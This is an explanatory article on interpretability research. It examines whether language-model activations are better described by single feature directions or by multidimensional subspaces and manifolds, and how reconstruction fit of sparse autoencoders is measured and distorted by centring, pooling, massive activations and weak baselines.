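# Do multidimensional features fit neural network activations better than single directions, and how can the fit be measured?

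## What does it mean to explain an activation with directions, subspaces or manifolds?

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. In a language model, each layer computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A vision model does the same for patches of an image. These vectors are called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out which properties of the input they represent. The individual entries of a vector, or neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore describe the activation as a sum of features, each of which stands for one property, such as that the text is in French, that it mentions a tennis match, or that the day it refers to is a Tuesday.

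Researchers disagree about the form a feature takes in that sum. In the older, simpler account, a feature is one fixed direction multiplied by one number. According to a growing body of work, some features fill a plane or a larger flat subspace, or a curved surface inside one, called a manifold. The choice matters in practice because most tools for decomposing activations look only for single directions.

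### One number for each direction

The one-dimensional account owes its usual statement to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks on synthetic data. They call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_M v_M

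Here x is the activation, with d entries, and each v is a fixed vector of the same length. Each f is a single number that depends on the input and is zero for most inputs. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work this way. The features can be complicated functions of the input, as long as the activation is a linear function of the features.

Word vectors gave early support for the idea that features are directions, since the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also argue that because a layer typically applies a linear function and then a non-linear one, a neuron in the next layer needs only one step to pick out a feature that lies along a direction. A feature in another format would take more layers to read.

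A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and language has far more than a few thousand properties worth tracking. A network can represent more features by using directions that are almost perpendicular, because the number of these that fit grows exponentially with d. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, a reading along another feature's direction is slightly wrong. Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. One of the toy networks had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

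Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions are needed to store M features when at most k are active at a time. They distinguish two properties that earlier writing treated as one: linear representation, which is the formula above, and linear accessibility, which means that a dot product with some fixed probe vector recovers each feature's value. If any decoding method is allowed, a dimension d on the order of k log(M/k) is enough. If the readout has to be linear, d on the order of k² log M is enough, and they prove that it cannot be much smaller. M can grow exponentially with d in both cases, so superposition is still possible, but linear readout allows far fewer features to be active at once.

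In their analysis, a feature's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' *probes*. The directions themselves can overlap a good deal, although they are commonly pictured as perpendicular. In their example, the directions for "cat" and "happy" are not perpendicular, yet both features are perfectly readable. Overlap between two directions is therefore weak evidence that the features belong together in one plane.

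### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns both the directions and the numbers in the formula from a large sample of activations. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of an SAE.

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a bias, which yields M scores, one for each direction, or atom, in the SAE's dictionary. M is much larger than the number of entries in the activation. An activation function then sets most of the scores to zero. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active atoms in advance. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its atom, then sums the results and adds another bias to produce the reconstruction x̂.

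Training adjusts both matrices to make the following quantity small, where h is the list of scores after the activation function:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_M|)

The squared distance measures reconstruction error, and the sum of scores, weighted by α, penalizes the use of many atoms. A larger α gives sparser and less accurate reconstructions. An SAE with no sparsity pressure could reconstruct its input well without separating anything of interest. TopK versions can omit the penalty because they cap the number of atoms used. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which have 4,096 entries. Their smaller dictionaries had 32,768 atoms, eight times the number of entries, and their sparsest setting used 64 of them to reconstruct an activation.

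Each atom in an SAE is a single direction by construction, and its score is never negative, so it can only contribute a point on a ray. An SAE will therefore return rays whatever the shape of the underlying features, and good reconstruction of the activations is no evidence that those features are rays.

### Planes and curved surfaces

The days of the week are the standard counterexample. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models, the representations of the seven days lie in order around a circle. If t counts the days from 0 to 6, the feature contributes something like

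cos(2πt/7) u + sin(2πt/7) w

where u and w are two perpendicular vectors. A single number along a single direction cannot do this. It can put the days in order, but then Sunday and Monday end up at opposite ends of the line.

Engels and colleagues accordingly generalize the one-dimensional formula:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + V_M f_M

Each f is now a short list of numbers, and each V is a matrix whose columns span the feature's subspace. Different subspaces must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of any unit vector from one and any unit vector from another stays below a small bound δ. This is called the multidimensional superposition hypothesis. When every list has length one, the formula reduces to the original.

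The new formula alone adds little, because any plane's contribution can be rewritten as two one-dimensional terms, one for each axis. The hypothesis therefore also requires each feature to be irreducible, meaning that no rotation can split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place might fail this test, as they could vary independently. The weekday circle is a better candidate, because knowing the cosine leaves only two possible values for the sine. This added requirement is why the paper presents its hypothesis as a stricter version of the old one.

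A plane is still a loose description of a circle, since most points in the plane correspond to no day at all. Bhalla and colleagues write down a model that keeps the shape, the additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ gᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few features i that are active

Here mᵢ is a point on the i-th feature's manifold, and the function gᵢ places that point in activation space. A feature's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to move along its manifold, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the manifold. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because an angle is enough to specify a point on it, and embedding dimension 2. The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension 2 and embedding dimension 3. Both dimensions are 1 for a ray from the origin, because each point on it is a number times a fixed direction. The linear representation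 hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold in the sum is a ray. In the general case, superposition means that the features' embedding dimensions add up to more than d.

Weekday activations only roughly form a circle. Engels and colleagues report that the cluster varies most in a kind of intensity, which sets the radius, so a cone is probably a better description. A cone's surface has intrinsic dimension 2 (angle and intensity) and embedding dimension 3.

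Bhalla and colleagues plot activations of Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and several other continuous concepts and find smooth curves and surfaces. They offer a mixture of manifolds as a model to reason with and don't claim that networks satisfy it. They also admit that their use of the word "manifold" is partly hopeful. Goodfire, the company where much of the work was done, published a plain-language account of it called *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* This account is more confident, and treats it as known that straight lines are not the basic units of everything a network represents.

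Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the one-dimensional account. They start from two observations that seem to count against it. SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn different atoms, and a broad atom in a small dictionary tends to split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. If directions were the real units, one might expect more agreement. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of directions, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then no other dictionary with the same size and number of active atoms per input rebuilds the activations exactly. A smaller dictionary that rebuilt them exactly would need at least twice as many active atoms on some inputs. They also show that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature should learn the most common ones first, and larger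 dictionaries should keep them.

They then looked for this in SAEs of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different text collections shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance.

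Bhalla and colleagues explain the instability differently. In their account, many sets of atoms can cover the same curved surface about equally well, so different training runs settle on different sets. The 70% figure makes it hard to argue that SAE atoms are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence against multidimensional features, because SAEs that covered the weekday circle with the same seven atoms at every dictionary size would also pass the test.

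### What "linear" means

Some of the disagreement is about a word. Victor Veitch recounts in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that he set out to learn whether the linear representation hypothesis was true and soon turned to the question of what it meant, having found at least three distinct things under that name. For the comparison of directions with subspaces and manifolds, these are the claims to keep apart:

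- Each feature is a single direction.
- Each feature lies in a small flat subspace of its own.
- Features combine by addition.

The weekday circle contradicts the claim about single directions but is compatible with the other two. Without the words "small" and "of its own", the subspace claim would be true of any set of vectors, because every set lies in some flat subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space.

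Chris Olah, who helped originate the hypothesis, responded to the weekday result in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the definition in the toy-models paper had conflated two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he wanted to keep "linear" for the second. On his definition, features must add, and making a feature more intense must scale its vector. Features can therefore have more than one dimension, but every point on a feature manifold must extend into a ray. In this geometry, which looks much like the weekday cone, length along a ray represents intensity and a change of angle represents a change of meaning.

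Olah cares more about whether features add and scale than about whether they are one-dimensional, because he expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if features turn out to be multidimensional. A probe for "Tuesday" would still find a direction, the ray through Tuesday's point on the circle, although there would be infinitely many such rays and no obvious reason to single out seven of them. If features did not add, however, basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights would be open again.

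In a footnote to their revised paper, Engels and colleagues agree with this. They call their features linear because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension. The two sides therefore disagree little about the facts. A question from the Anthropic note remains, which is how to tell a multidimensional feature from a handful of one-dimensional features that happen to occur together. Olah suggests continuity as a sign. If the network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, a single continuous feature is the more natural reading. In a check of this kind in the revised paper, phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted activations in layer 30 of Mistral 7B along the circle towards the neighbouring day. The check is a two-dimensional plot of a few synthetic phrases, so it is evidence about weekdays but little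 else.

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) present a harder case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They draw on Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks encode some concepts linearly from the strong hypothesis that they encode all concepts linearly. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong hypothesis, and they found one in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and carry a single state vector forward. The networks had to memorize up to nine random symbols and repeat them.

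If each position in the sequence had its own subspace, swapping the contents of that subspace between two runs should swap the symbol at that position. The swap worked every time in networks with 1,024 state entries and 91% of the time in those with 512. It never worked in networks with 48 or 64 entries, although they solved the task with at least 95% accuracy. These smaller networks instead stored the symbol at each position at its own order of magnitude. Subtracting one symbol's vector and adding another's, both scaled for the position, changed the output correctly in 83% to 87% of cases. The paper calls these onion representations because each position corresponds to a layer, and any direction cuts through several layers.

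Additivity seems to hold, at least roughly, for the onion, because the successful intervention itself adds vectors. But the onion has no separate subspace for each position, and it breaks Olah's rule about intensity, since lengthening a symbol's vector moves the symbol to a different place in the sequence. This makes it a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. However, it was found in tiny networks short of space on an artificial task, and larger networks of the same kind did develop linear subspaces, so it gives little reason to expect onions in a large language model.

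### What a better fit could mean

The claim that subspaces or manifolds "fit better" than directions can mean three different things, and the weekday circle is enough to show how they differ.

A better fit can mean lower total error, with reconstructions that lie closer to the activations. Researchers usually report this as explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the dictionary reproduces. Used alone, this measure favours whichever dictionary uses more numbers to describe an activation. A block of two directions that switches on as a unit contributes two numbers and an atom contributes one, so a comparison of 64 blocks with 64 atoms gives the blocks twice as many numbers.

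A better fit can mean lower error at equal complexity, but that requires choosing a measure of complexity. Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week sit exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon. A dictionary of seven single directions, one pointing at each day, reconstructs every day exactly with one active number. A single two-dimensional block also reconstructs every day exactly, with two active numbers but only two stored directions. Which explanation is simpler therefore depends on whether we count active numbers or stored directions.

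A better fit can also mean a more accurate account of what the network uses. Reconstruction error is not much help in judging this. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must have preserved their geometry, even if it is scattered among the atoms, so a low error doesn't show whether the geometry or the atoms are the useful unit. Experiments that alter activations test this more directly. Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to questions like "two days from Monday" almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Even so, they call it unclear whether multidimensional features are the best description of what models use. Interventions also do not always show which description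 is better. In the largest recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues tested, swapping linear subspaces worked 100% of the time and the onion intervention worked 94% of the time.

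## How is reconstruction fit calculated, and what can distort it?

The usual measures of fit all start from the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of this distance over a sample of activations. Some researchers also divide it by the number of entries in the vector. An MSE of 40 could be excellent in one layer and terrible in another, because activations differ in size between models and layers, so most papers report a ratio. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the error by the variance of the activations around their mean x̄:

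FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Explained variance, or R², is 1 − FVU. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that always returns the mean activation, and negative for anything worse than that.

Cosine similarity, the other common measure, compares only directions:

cos(x, x̂) = (x · x̂) ÷ (‖x‖ ‖x̂‖)

A reconstruction with the right direction but half the right length still has a cosine similarity of 1. Even if the reconstruction has the best possible length for its direction, the share of the activation's squared length that it reproduces is the square of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.95 means that about 10% is missing. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, report both cosine similarity and unexplained variance for SAEs trained on vectors of 64 or 128 numbers, each summarizing a year of satellite observations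 of one ten-metre pixel. On vectors from a model called Tessera, their better SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.96 and left 8.4% of the variance unexplained.

### Centring and pooling

The definition of FVU above subtracts the mean in the denominator, which is called centring. Without centring, the denominator is the average squared norm of the activations, and the measured fit can be much higher. Suppose the mean activation has squared norm 90, the variance around it is 10, and the mean squared error is 2. The fit is 80% with centring (1 − 2/10) and 98% without it (1 − 2/100), because the average squared norm is 90 + 10 = 100.

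The uncentred figure counts reproducing the mean as fit, even though an SAE's decoder bias can supply the mean without using any atoms. In this example, a reconstruction that always returned the mean would score 90% without centring and 0% with it. Cosine similarity has the same weakness, since the mean would have a cosine of about 0.95 with a typical activation.

The score also depends on how the tokens are combined. A pooled score divides the sum of all tokens' errors by the sum of their squared norms or variances. Another method computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios. For example, in a sample of 100 tokens, one might have squared norm 1,000,000 and error 1,000, while the other 99 each have squared norm 100 and error 40. The total error is 4,960 and the total squared norm is 1,009,900, so the pooled uncentred score is 99.5%. But the fit for each of the 99 ordinary tokens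 is only 60%, and the average over all tokens is 60.4%.

Both figures are correct. The pooled score matches an SAE's training loss, which is a sum of squared errors. But it is a poor measure of fit for the typical token, because a single token here accounts for 99% of the denominator.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions. Early layers create them, and researchers link them to attention sinks, tokens that draw a lot of attention from other tokens largely regardless of content. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found that very few principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. The largest values in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B reached about 8,000, compared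 with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on SAE scores. They trained TopK SAEs on middle-layer activations from ten language models, with four atoms for every entry in the activation and 64 active atoms per token. In these layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction of greatest variance. If w is that share, the centred FVU splits into two parts:

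FVU = w × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU outside PC1

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the FVU outside PC1 is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. For Qwen 2.5 7B this factor is roughly 890. These are the results for five of the models on held-out text:

| Model | Share of variance along PC1 | Explained variance | Explained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
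| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

Qwen has the highest explained variance in the table but the worst fit outside PC1, while Gemma has the lowest explained variance but the second-best fit outside PC1. Centring does not help here because the problem is enormous variance along one direction, not a large mean.

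The same distortion can make a real improvement look negligible. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations after subtracting the PC1 component, which they then added back to the reconstruction. They call this a bypass. For Qwen, it raised explained variance only from 99.96% to 99.98%, but it reduced the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 from 33.0% to 21.8%. When a token had a massive activation, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active atoms were aligned with PC1. In the other models, the bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by only 0.8% to 4.9%.

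Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance". The name is slightly misleading because it implies that PC1 is dispensable, when the network uses that component for its attention sinks. Excluding PC1 is also a weighting choice, and the second or third component could dominate the remaining variance. No score is neutral, but separating PC1 from the rest at least shows how much of a high score comes from one direction.

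Normalizing the activations also changes the weighting. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre each token's activation and rescale it to a standard size before encoding. For one of these SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original activation space but only 1.03 times in the normalized space. They also tried whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions have similar variance. On Qwen, an SAE trained this way had 39.4% less error outside PC1 than the standard SAE but 2.4 times as much total error, so which SAE fits better depends on the measure used.

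The choice of tokens can matter as much as the formula. In Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activations sit mainly at the first position of the text, and excluding that position reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, the share stays at 99.7% after the same exclusion. The Llama result may explain why Li and Subramani, who took activations only at the words they were studying, saw no such collapse in that model. Delisle and Tan tested Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs for Qwen models, and found that the FVU outside PC1 was 92 to 220 times the total FVU in the early and middle layers they tested. The ratio fell to about 1.03 after they removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms.

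A dictionary is also likely to fit its training data better than new text, though the difference was small in these experiments. For the nine models with both figures, the share left unexplained outside PC1 on held-out tokens was within 1.4 percentage points of the share on training tokens, and for four of them it was slightly lower. Larger dictionaries and unfamiliar text would be a harder test, because these SAEs had few atoms and the held-out text came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles as the training text.

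The problem also occurs in the vision model DINOv2, where SAEs explained 98.7% of the variance of image-patch activations but only about 66% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1).

### Why a perfect fit does not identify the features

Even if all these conventions are settled and a dictionary reconstructs the activations with no error, its atoms need not be the network's features. Delisle and Tan prove this even for the simplest signal, a single direction v multiplied by a number a that varies from token to token.

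Let u be any unit vector perpendicular to v, and θ any angle between 0° and 90°. Define two atoms:

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u
d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

When a is positive, both atoms get the score a/(2 cos θ). Their components along u cancel, their components along v add up to a, and the reconstruction is exactly av. Two more atoms, −d₊ and −d₋, reconstruct av in the same way when a is negative. An encoder can compute these scores, and a TopK SAE with k of at least 2 will keep them. Every θ gives a different dictionary that reconstructs av exactly, so there are infinitely many such dictionaries, and none of them contains v.

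Replacing u with another perpendicular vector gives a dictionary that fits equally well. The dot product between an atom of the old dictionary and an atom of the new one has magnitude cos²θ, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. Two SAEs can therefore both reconstruct the same one-dimensional signal with zero error even when every atom in one is nearly perpendicular to every atom in the other.

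This also makes it hard to tell how many dimensions a feature has. The signal always lies on a line, but the two atoms always fire together and span a plane, so someone who looked only at the dictionary could easily take them for a two-dimensional feature.

This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which compares dictionaries with the same number of active atoms. Here the true description needs one active atom, while the alternatives use two. An SAE with 64 active atoms has many more than it needs for a token dominated by one direction.

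The proof concerns a single direction with no other features present, but Delisle and Tan found the pattern it predicts in real SAEs, where the most important atoms were less reproducible than average. They ranked atoms by how much the language model's prediction error rose when they deleted an atom from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important atoms had no close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 expected for 50 atoms chosen at random.

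The construction explains how this can happen, because deleting one atom of the pair removes the cancellation along u and leaves a squared error of a²/(4 cos²θ). At θ = 60° this error is a², the same as from deleting both atoms, and at larger angles it is greater. An atom can therefore look very important because it cancels an error that another atom introduces. Consistent with this, when Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each top atom that lay outside PC1, they still got 88% to 100% of the damage in four models.

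A penalty on the size of the scores breaks the tie, because in the construction the scores add up to |a|/cos θ, which is smallest when the atoms point along v. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2, and the proportion of top-50 atoms that recurred between seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The unexplained share outside PC1 barely changed, from 13.94% to 13.87%, so reconstruction alone could not have distinguished the two sets of SAEs.

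Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show something similar on synthetic data where the true directions are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, summed about 20 at a time to make activations, and trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms and an active count of 20. In their more realistic setting, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions. The other three types, which fix the active count less strictly, recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most common.

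Very different dictionaries reached the same explained variance here, but at 71%, they don't show that the wrong atoms can give zero error. The results also suggest that TopK is not generally at fault. It did best here, where the active count roughly matched the number of true directions in each activation, and did badly on massive activations, where it had dozens more atoms than it needed.

### Fit against active count

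A dictionary that is allowed to use more atoms for each activation will nearly always reconstruct it better. In Delisle and Tan's experiments with GPT-2, the unexplained share outside PC1 was 18.3% with 32 active atoms, 14.9% with 64 and 11.3% with 128. These three SAEs lie on the same curve of error against active atoms, so the differences between them don't show which kind of dictionary is better. If one paper reports 11.3% for a new method and another reports 14.9% for an old one, the new method may have scored better only because it used twice as many atoms.

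Researchers compare methods by plotting each one's fit against active count. If one curve is higher everywhere, that method fits better at every level of sparsity tested. If the curves cross, which method fits better depends on the active count. A comparison should at least use the same active count for both methods, though testing only one count can miss a crossing.

Dictionary size can also affect the fit. With 64 active atoms in GPT-2, doubling the number of atoms lowered the unexplained share from 14.9% to 13.1%, and halving it raised the share to 17.6%, nearly as large an increase as from halving the active count. But on the satellite data, Benson and colleagues found that going from 512 to 2,048 atoms at an active count of 16 changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point.

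The active count should be measured on the test data, because it can differ from the intended count. Delisle and Tan aimed for 64 active atoms when tuning SAEs with a penalty on the scores, but got an average of 49 in GPT-2 and 74 in Gemma 2 2B. The count should also include numbers transmitted outside the dictionary. The bypass transmits the PC1 component separately, so it uses 65 numbers, compared with 64 for the standard SAE. When Delisle and Tan cut it to 63 atoms plus PC1, it kept 99.4% of its advantage on Qwen and 68% to 80% on three other models.

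Comparing blocks with single directions at equal numbers of active features favors blocks, because each active block contributes several coefficients. Matching the number of coefficients favors single directions, because choosing four separate directions takes more information than choosing one block of four. Comparing description lengths instead accounts for both differences.

### How well would a poor dictionary do?

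A score of 80% is weak evidence for a method if random directions score 78%, so researchers use several kinds of control to find out how much of a score is due to the method.

The most familiar baseline is PCA with the same number of components. PCA gives the best reconstruction from one fixed subspace of a given dimension, but it uses the same directions for every token. Delisle and Tan also tried an adaptive version that picks the 64 largest components separately for each token. On GPT-2, fixed PCA left 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, adaptive PCA 36% and the standard SAE 14%. On Qwen, the figures were 59%, 47% and 32%. The SAE's advantage over fixed PCA therefore comes partly from choosing directions for each token and partly from having a larger and better set of directions to choose from.

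A frozen random dictionary separates those two sources more clearly. Its directions stay at random values and only the encoder learns, so the SAE can choose among thousands of directions but cannot improve them. Benson and colleagues ran this control on vectors from AlphaEarth, a satellite model with 64-dimensional outputs. With 16 active components, PCA explained 70% of the variance and the frozen dictionary explained 78%. A trained dictionary explained 97.3%. On Tessera, the frozen dictionary did about as well as PCA (54% against 52%), and the trained SAEs again did far better.

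Only the reconstruction score clearly improved with training. Benson and colleagues also checked how many of 20 groups of land-cover concepts each atom tracked, and found that 88% of trained atoms and 89% of random atoms tracked at most one. An atom active on only 1.6% of pixels can hardly track many groups, whether or not it has been trained.

Korznikov and colleagues report a much smaller gap for language models and conclude that random baselines "match" trained SAEs in reconstruction. At an active count of 160 on Gemma 2 2B, a trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for one with a fully frozen random dictionary and 60% for one with a frozen encoder. Only a "soft-frozen" baseline came close, at 79%, and its atoms can move during training as long as their cosine with their starting point is at least 0.8.

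That is a loose restriction in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An atom can turn by up to 37°, which can give it a component of length 0.6 in whatever direction training moves it. The soft-frozen result is good evidence that an SAE can fit well without moving its atoms far, and so that a high score doesn't show that the atoms have reached true features. It doesn't show that random directions fit as well as learned ones, and the fully frozen result suggests they don't. The comparison may also look closer than it is, because Delisle and Tan found 78% of the variance along PC1 in the middle layer of the same model.

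Another control tests whether the network, rather than the dictionary, has learned something. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 active atoms on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Explained variance and cosine similarity were broadly similar for the trained and randomized networks. Both were often much lower when a trained network received fresh random noise in place of each token's usual input vector.

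Heap and colleagues suggest that text has a sparse structure, which a random network preserves or even strengthens. Their toy models show that both are possible. An SAE can then reconstruct the activations well by detecting which token is present. Their other measurements fit this reading: atoms from the randomized networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while atoms from the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. This suggests the trained networks contained something more that the reconstruction scores did not measure.

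This control would be especially useful for comparing directions with subspaces. If blocks fit better than atoms by the same margin on a randomized network as on a trained one, the advantage probably comes from the statistics of the text or the flexibility of blocks, and is weak evidence about the shape of learned features.

### What a report of fit should contain

Benson and colleagues come close to a model report: they give the formula, state that the data are held out, compare methods at several active counts with three training runs each, and include both PCA and a frozen dictionary. For language models, the effect of massive activations calls for a few additions. A reader needs to know:

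- the formula, including whether it subtracts the mean and whether it pools tokens or averages over them;
- any normalization or filtering of the activations, with the score in the original space as well;
- which tokens the score covers, in particular whether it includes the first position;
- the share of variance along PC1, and the fit outside it;
- the fit at several measured active counts, with the size of the dictionary and of any blocks;
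- the variation between random seeds;
- the scores of PCA and a frozen random dictionary at the same active count, and of the same method on a randomized network if the claim is about what the network has learned.

Even a complete report of this kind describes the average over all features. Restricted R² measures how well the dictionary captures one particular feature, and the change in the network's loss measures how well the network still performs with the reconstruction.

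## How can one test whether a concept's activations form a line, a plane or a curve?

To study the shape of a single concept, researchers first isolate the part of the activations that varies with it. For the days of the week, they might get a cloud of points by collecting activations at tokens that name a day, or by rebuilding activations from only the SAE atoms that respond to days.

Engels and colleagues require features to be irreducible, because points scattered over a plane do not by themselves establish a two-dimensional feature. They also define two measures of irreducibility that can be computed for any cloud of points.

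### Can a rotation split the cloud?

Let f be the list of numbers that describes a feature on an input where it is active. Rotate and shift the cloud of these points, then divide the new coordinates into two groups, a and b. Engels and colleagues call the feature reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and division gives a probability distribution p that meets at least one of these conditions:

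- It is separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b.
- It is a mixture: p = w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂, where p₁ and p₂ never overlap and b is zero throughout p₁. A share w of the points then lies in a lower-dimensional slice of the space.

Any Gaussian cloud is separable, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent. Indicators for the current token's language form a mixture, because only one is on at a time.

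Noisy activations never meet these conditions exactly, so the test uses a graded version of each:

S(f) = minimum over rotations of I(a; b)

M_ε(f) = maximum over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

S is the separability index. I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits one learns about b from knowing a. M, the mixture index, is the largest share of the points that fits inside a thin band, where v sets the band's orientation, c its position and ε its relative thickness. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

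In two dimensions a single angle describes the rotation, so S is easy to compute. Engels and colleagues subtract the mean, rescale the points to a standard size and try 1,000 angles. At each angle they lay a 40-by-40 grid over the cloud and take the share of points in each cell as p(a, b). Adding up the rows and columns gives p(a) and p(b), and then

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) p(b)) ]

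S is the lowest of the 1,000 values. There are too many possible bands to try them all, so to compute M, they give the band a soft edge and adjust v and c by gradient descent for 10,000 steps, gradually sharpening the edge.

If points are spread evenly around a circle, the cloud looks the same from every angle, so no rotation removes the dependence between the coordinates. The band containing the most points lies just inside the circle's edge, where the curve runs almost parallel to it. With ε = 0.1, this band contains about 22% of the points, so even a perfect circle has a mixture index well above zero. One of the paper's synthetic clouds, which contained a line of points, had 36% of its points in the best band, compared with 18% for an irreducible cloud. The separability index S was at least 0.5 bits for both, so it would not have distinguished them on its own.

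Neither index tests specifically for a circle. Suppose the activations for each weekday sit in a tight cluster. One coordinate is then usually enough to identify the day, and with it the other coordinate, so S would be high for almost any arrangement of the seven clusters. If the days are equally common, M cannot fall below 2/7, or 29%, because a line can pass through any two clusters.

S also comes out too high when there are few points. A few hundred points spread over 1,600 cells will show some dependence by chance, even if the coordinates are independent. Shuffling one coordinate among the points and recomputing the mutual information shows how much to expect from chance.

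Both indices measure the statistics of the activations, not how the network uses them. Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition, under which a subspace is reducible if the network could process its parts separately and still give the same answers. They decided against it because it requires choosing a set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without knowing in advance what those features were.

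### Searching GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

The search starts by clustering SAE atoms by cosine similarity. If a dictionary has many atoms in the plane of a circle, some of them must point in similar directions, so clustering should bring them together. Atoms can also be grouped by how often they are active together. For each cluster, Engels and colleagues set the scores of all other atoms to zero and rebuilt the activations that used at least one atom in the cluster. They then projected the rebuilt activations onto the leading principal components and looked for irreducible shapes. On synthetic data with circles in two perpendicular planes, this method recovered both circles almost exactly.

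In GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of them by eye. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M), with ε = 0.1. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Three clusters picked at random would all rank in the top 28 about once in 50,000 draws, so the score agrees well with what a person sees. But most of the other clusters near the top, including one for the word "such" and another for the letter "B", have no obvious multidimensional meaning, so a high rank is little more than a reason to look at a cluster.

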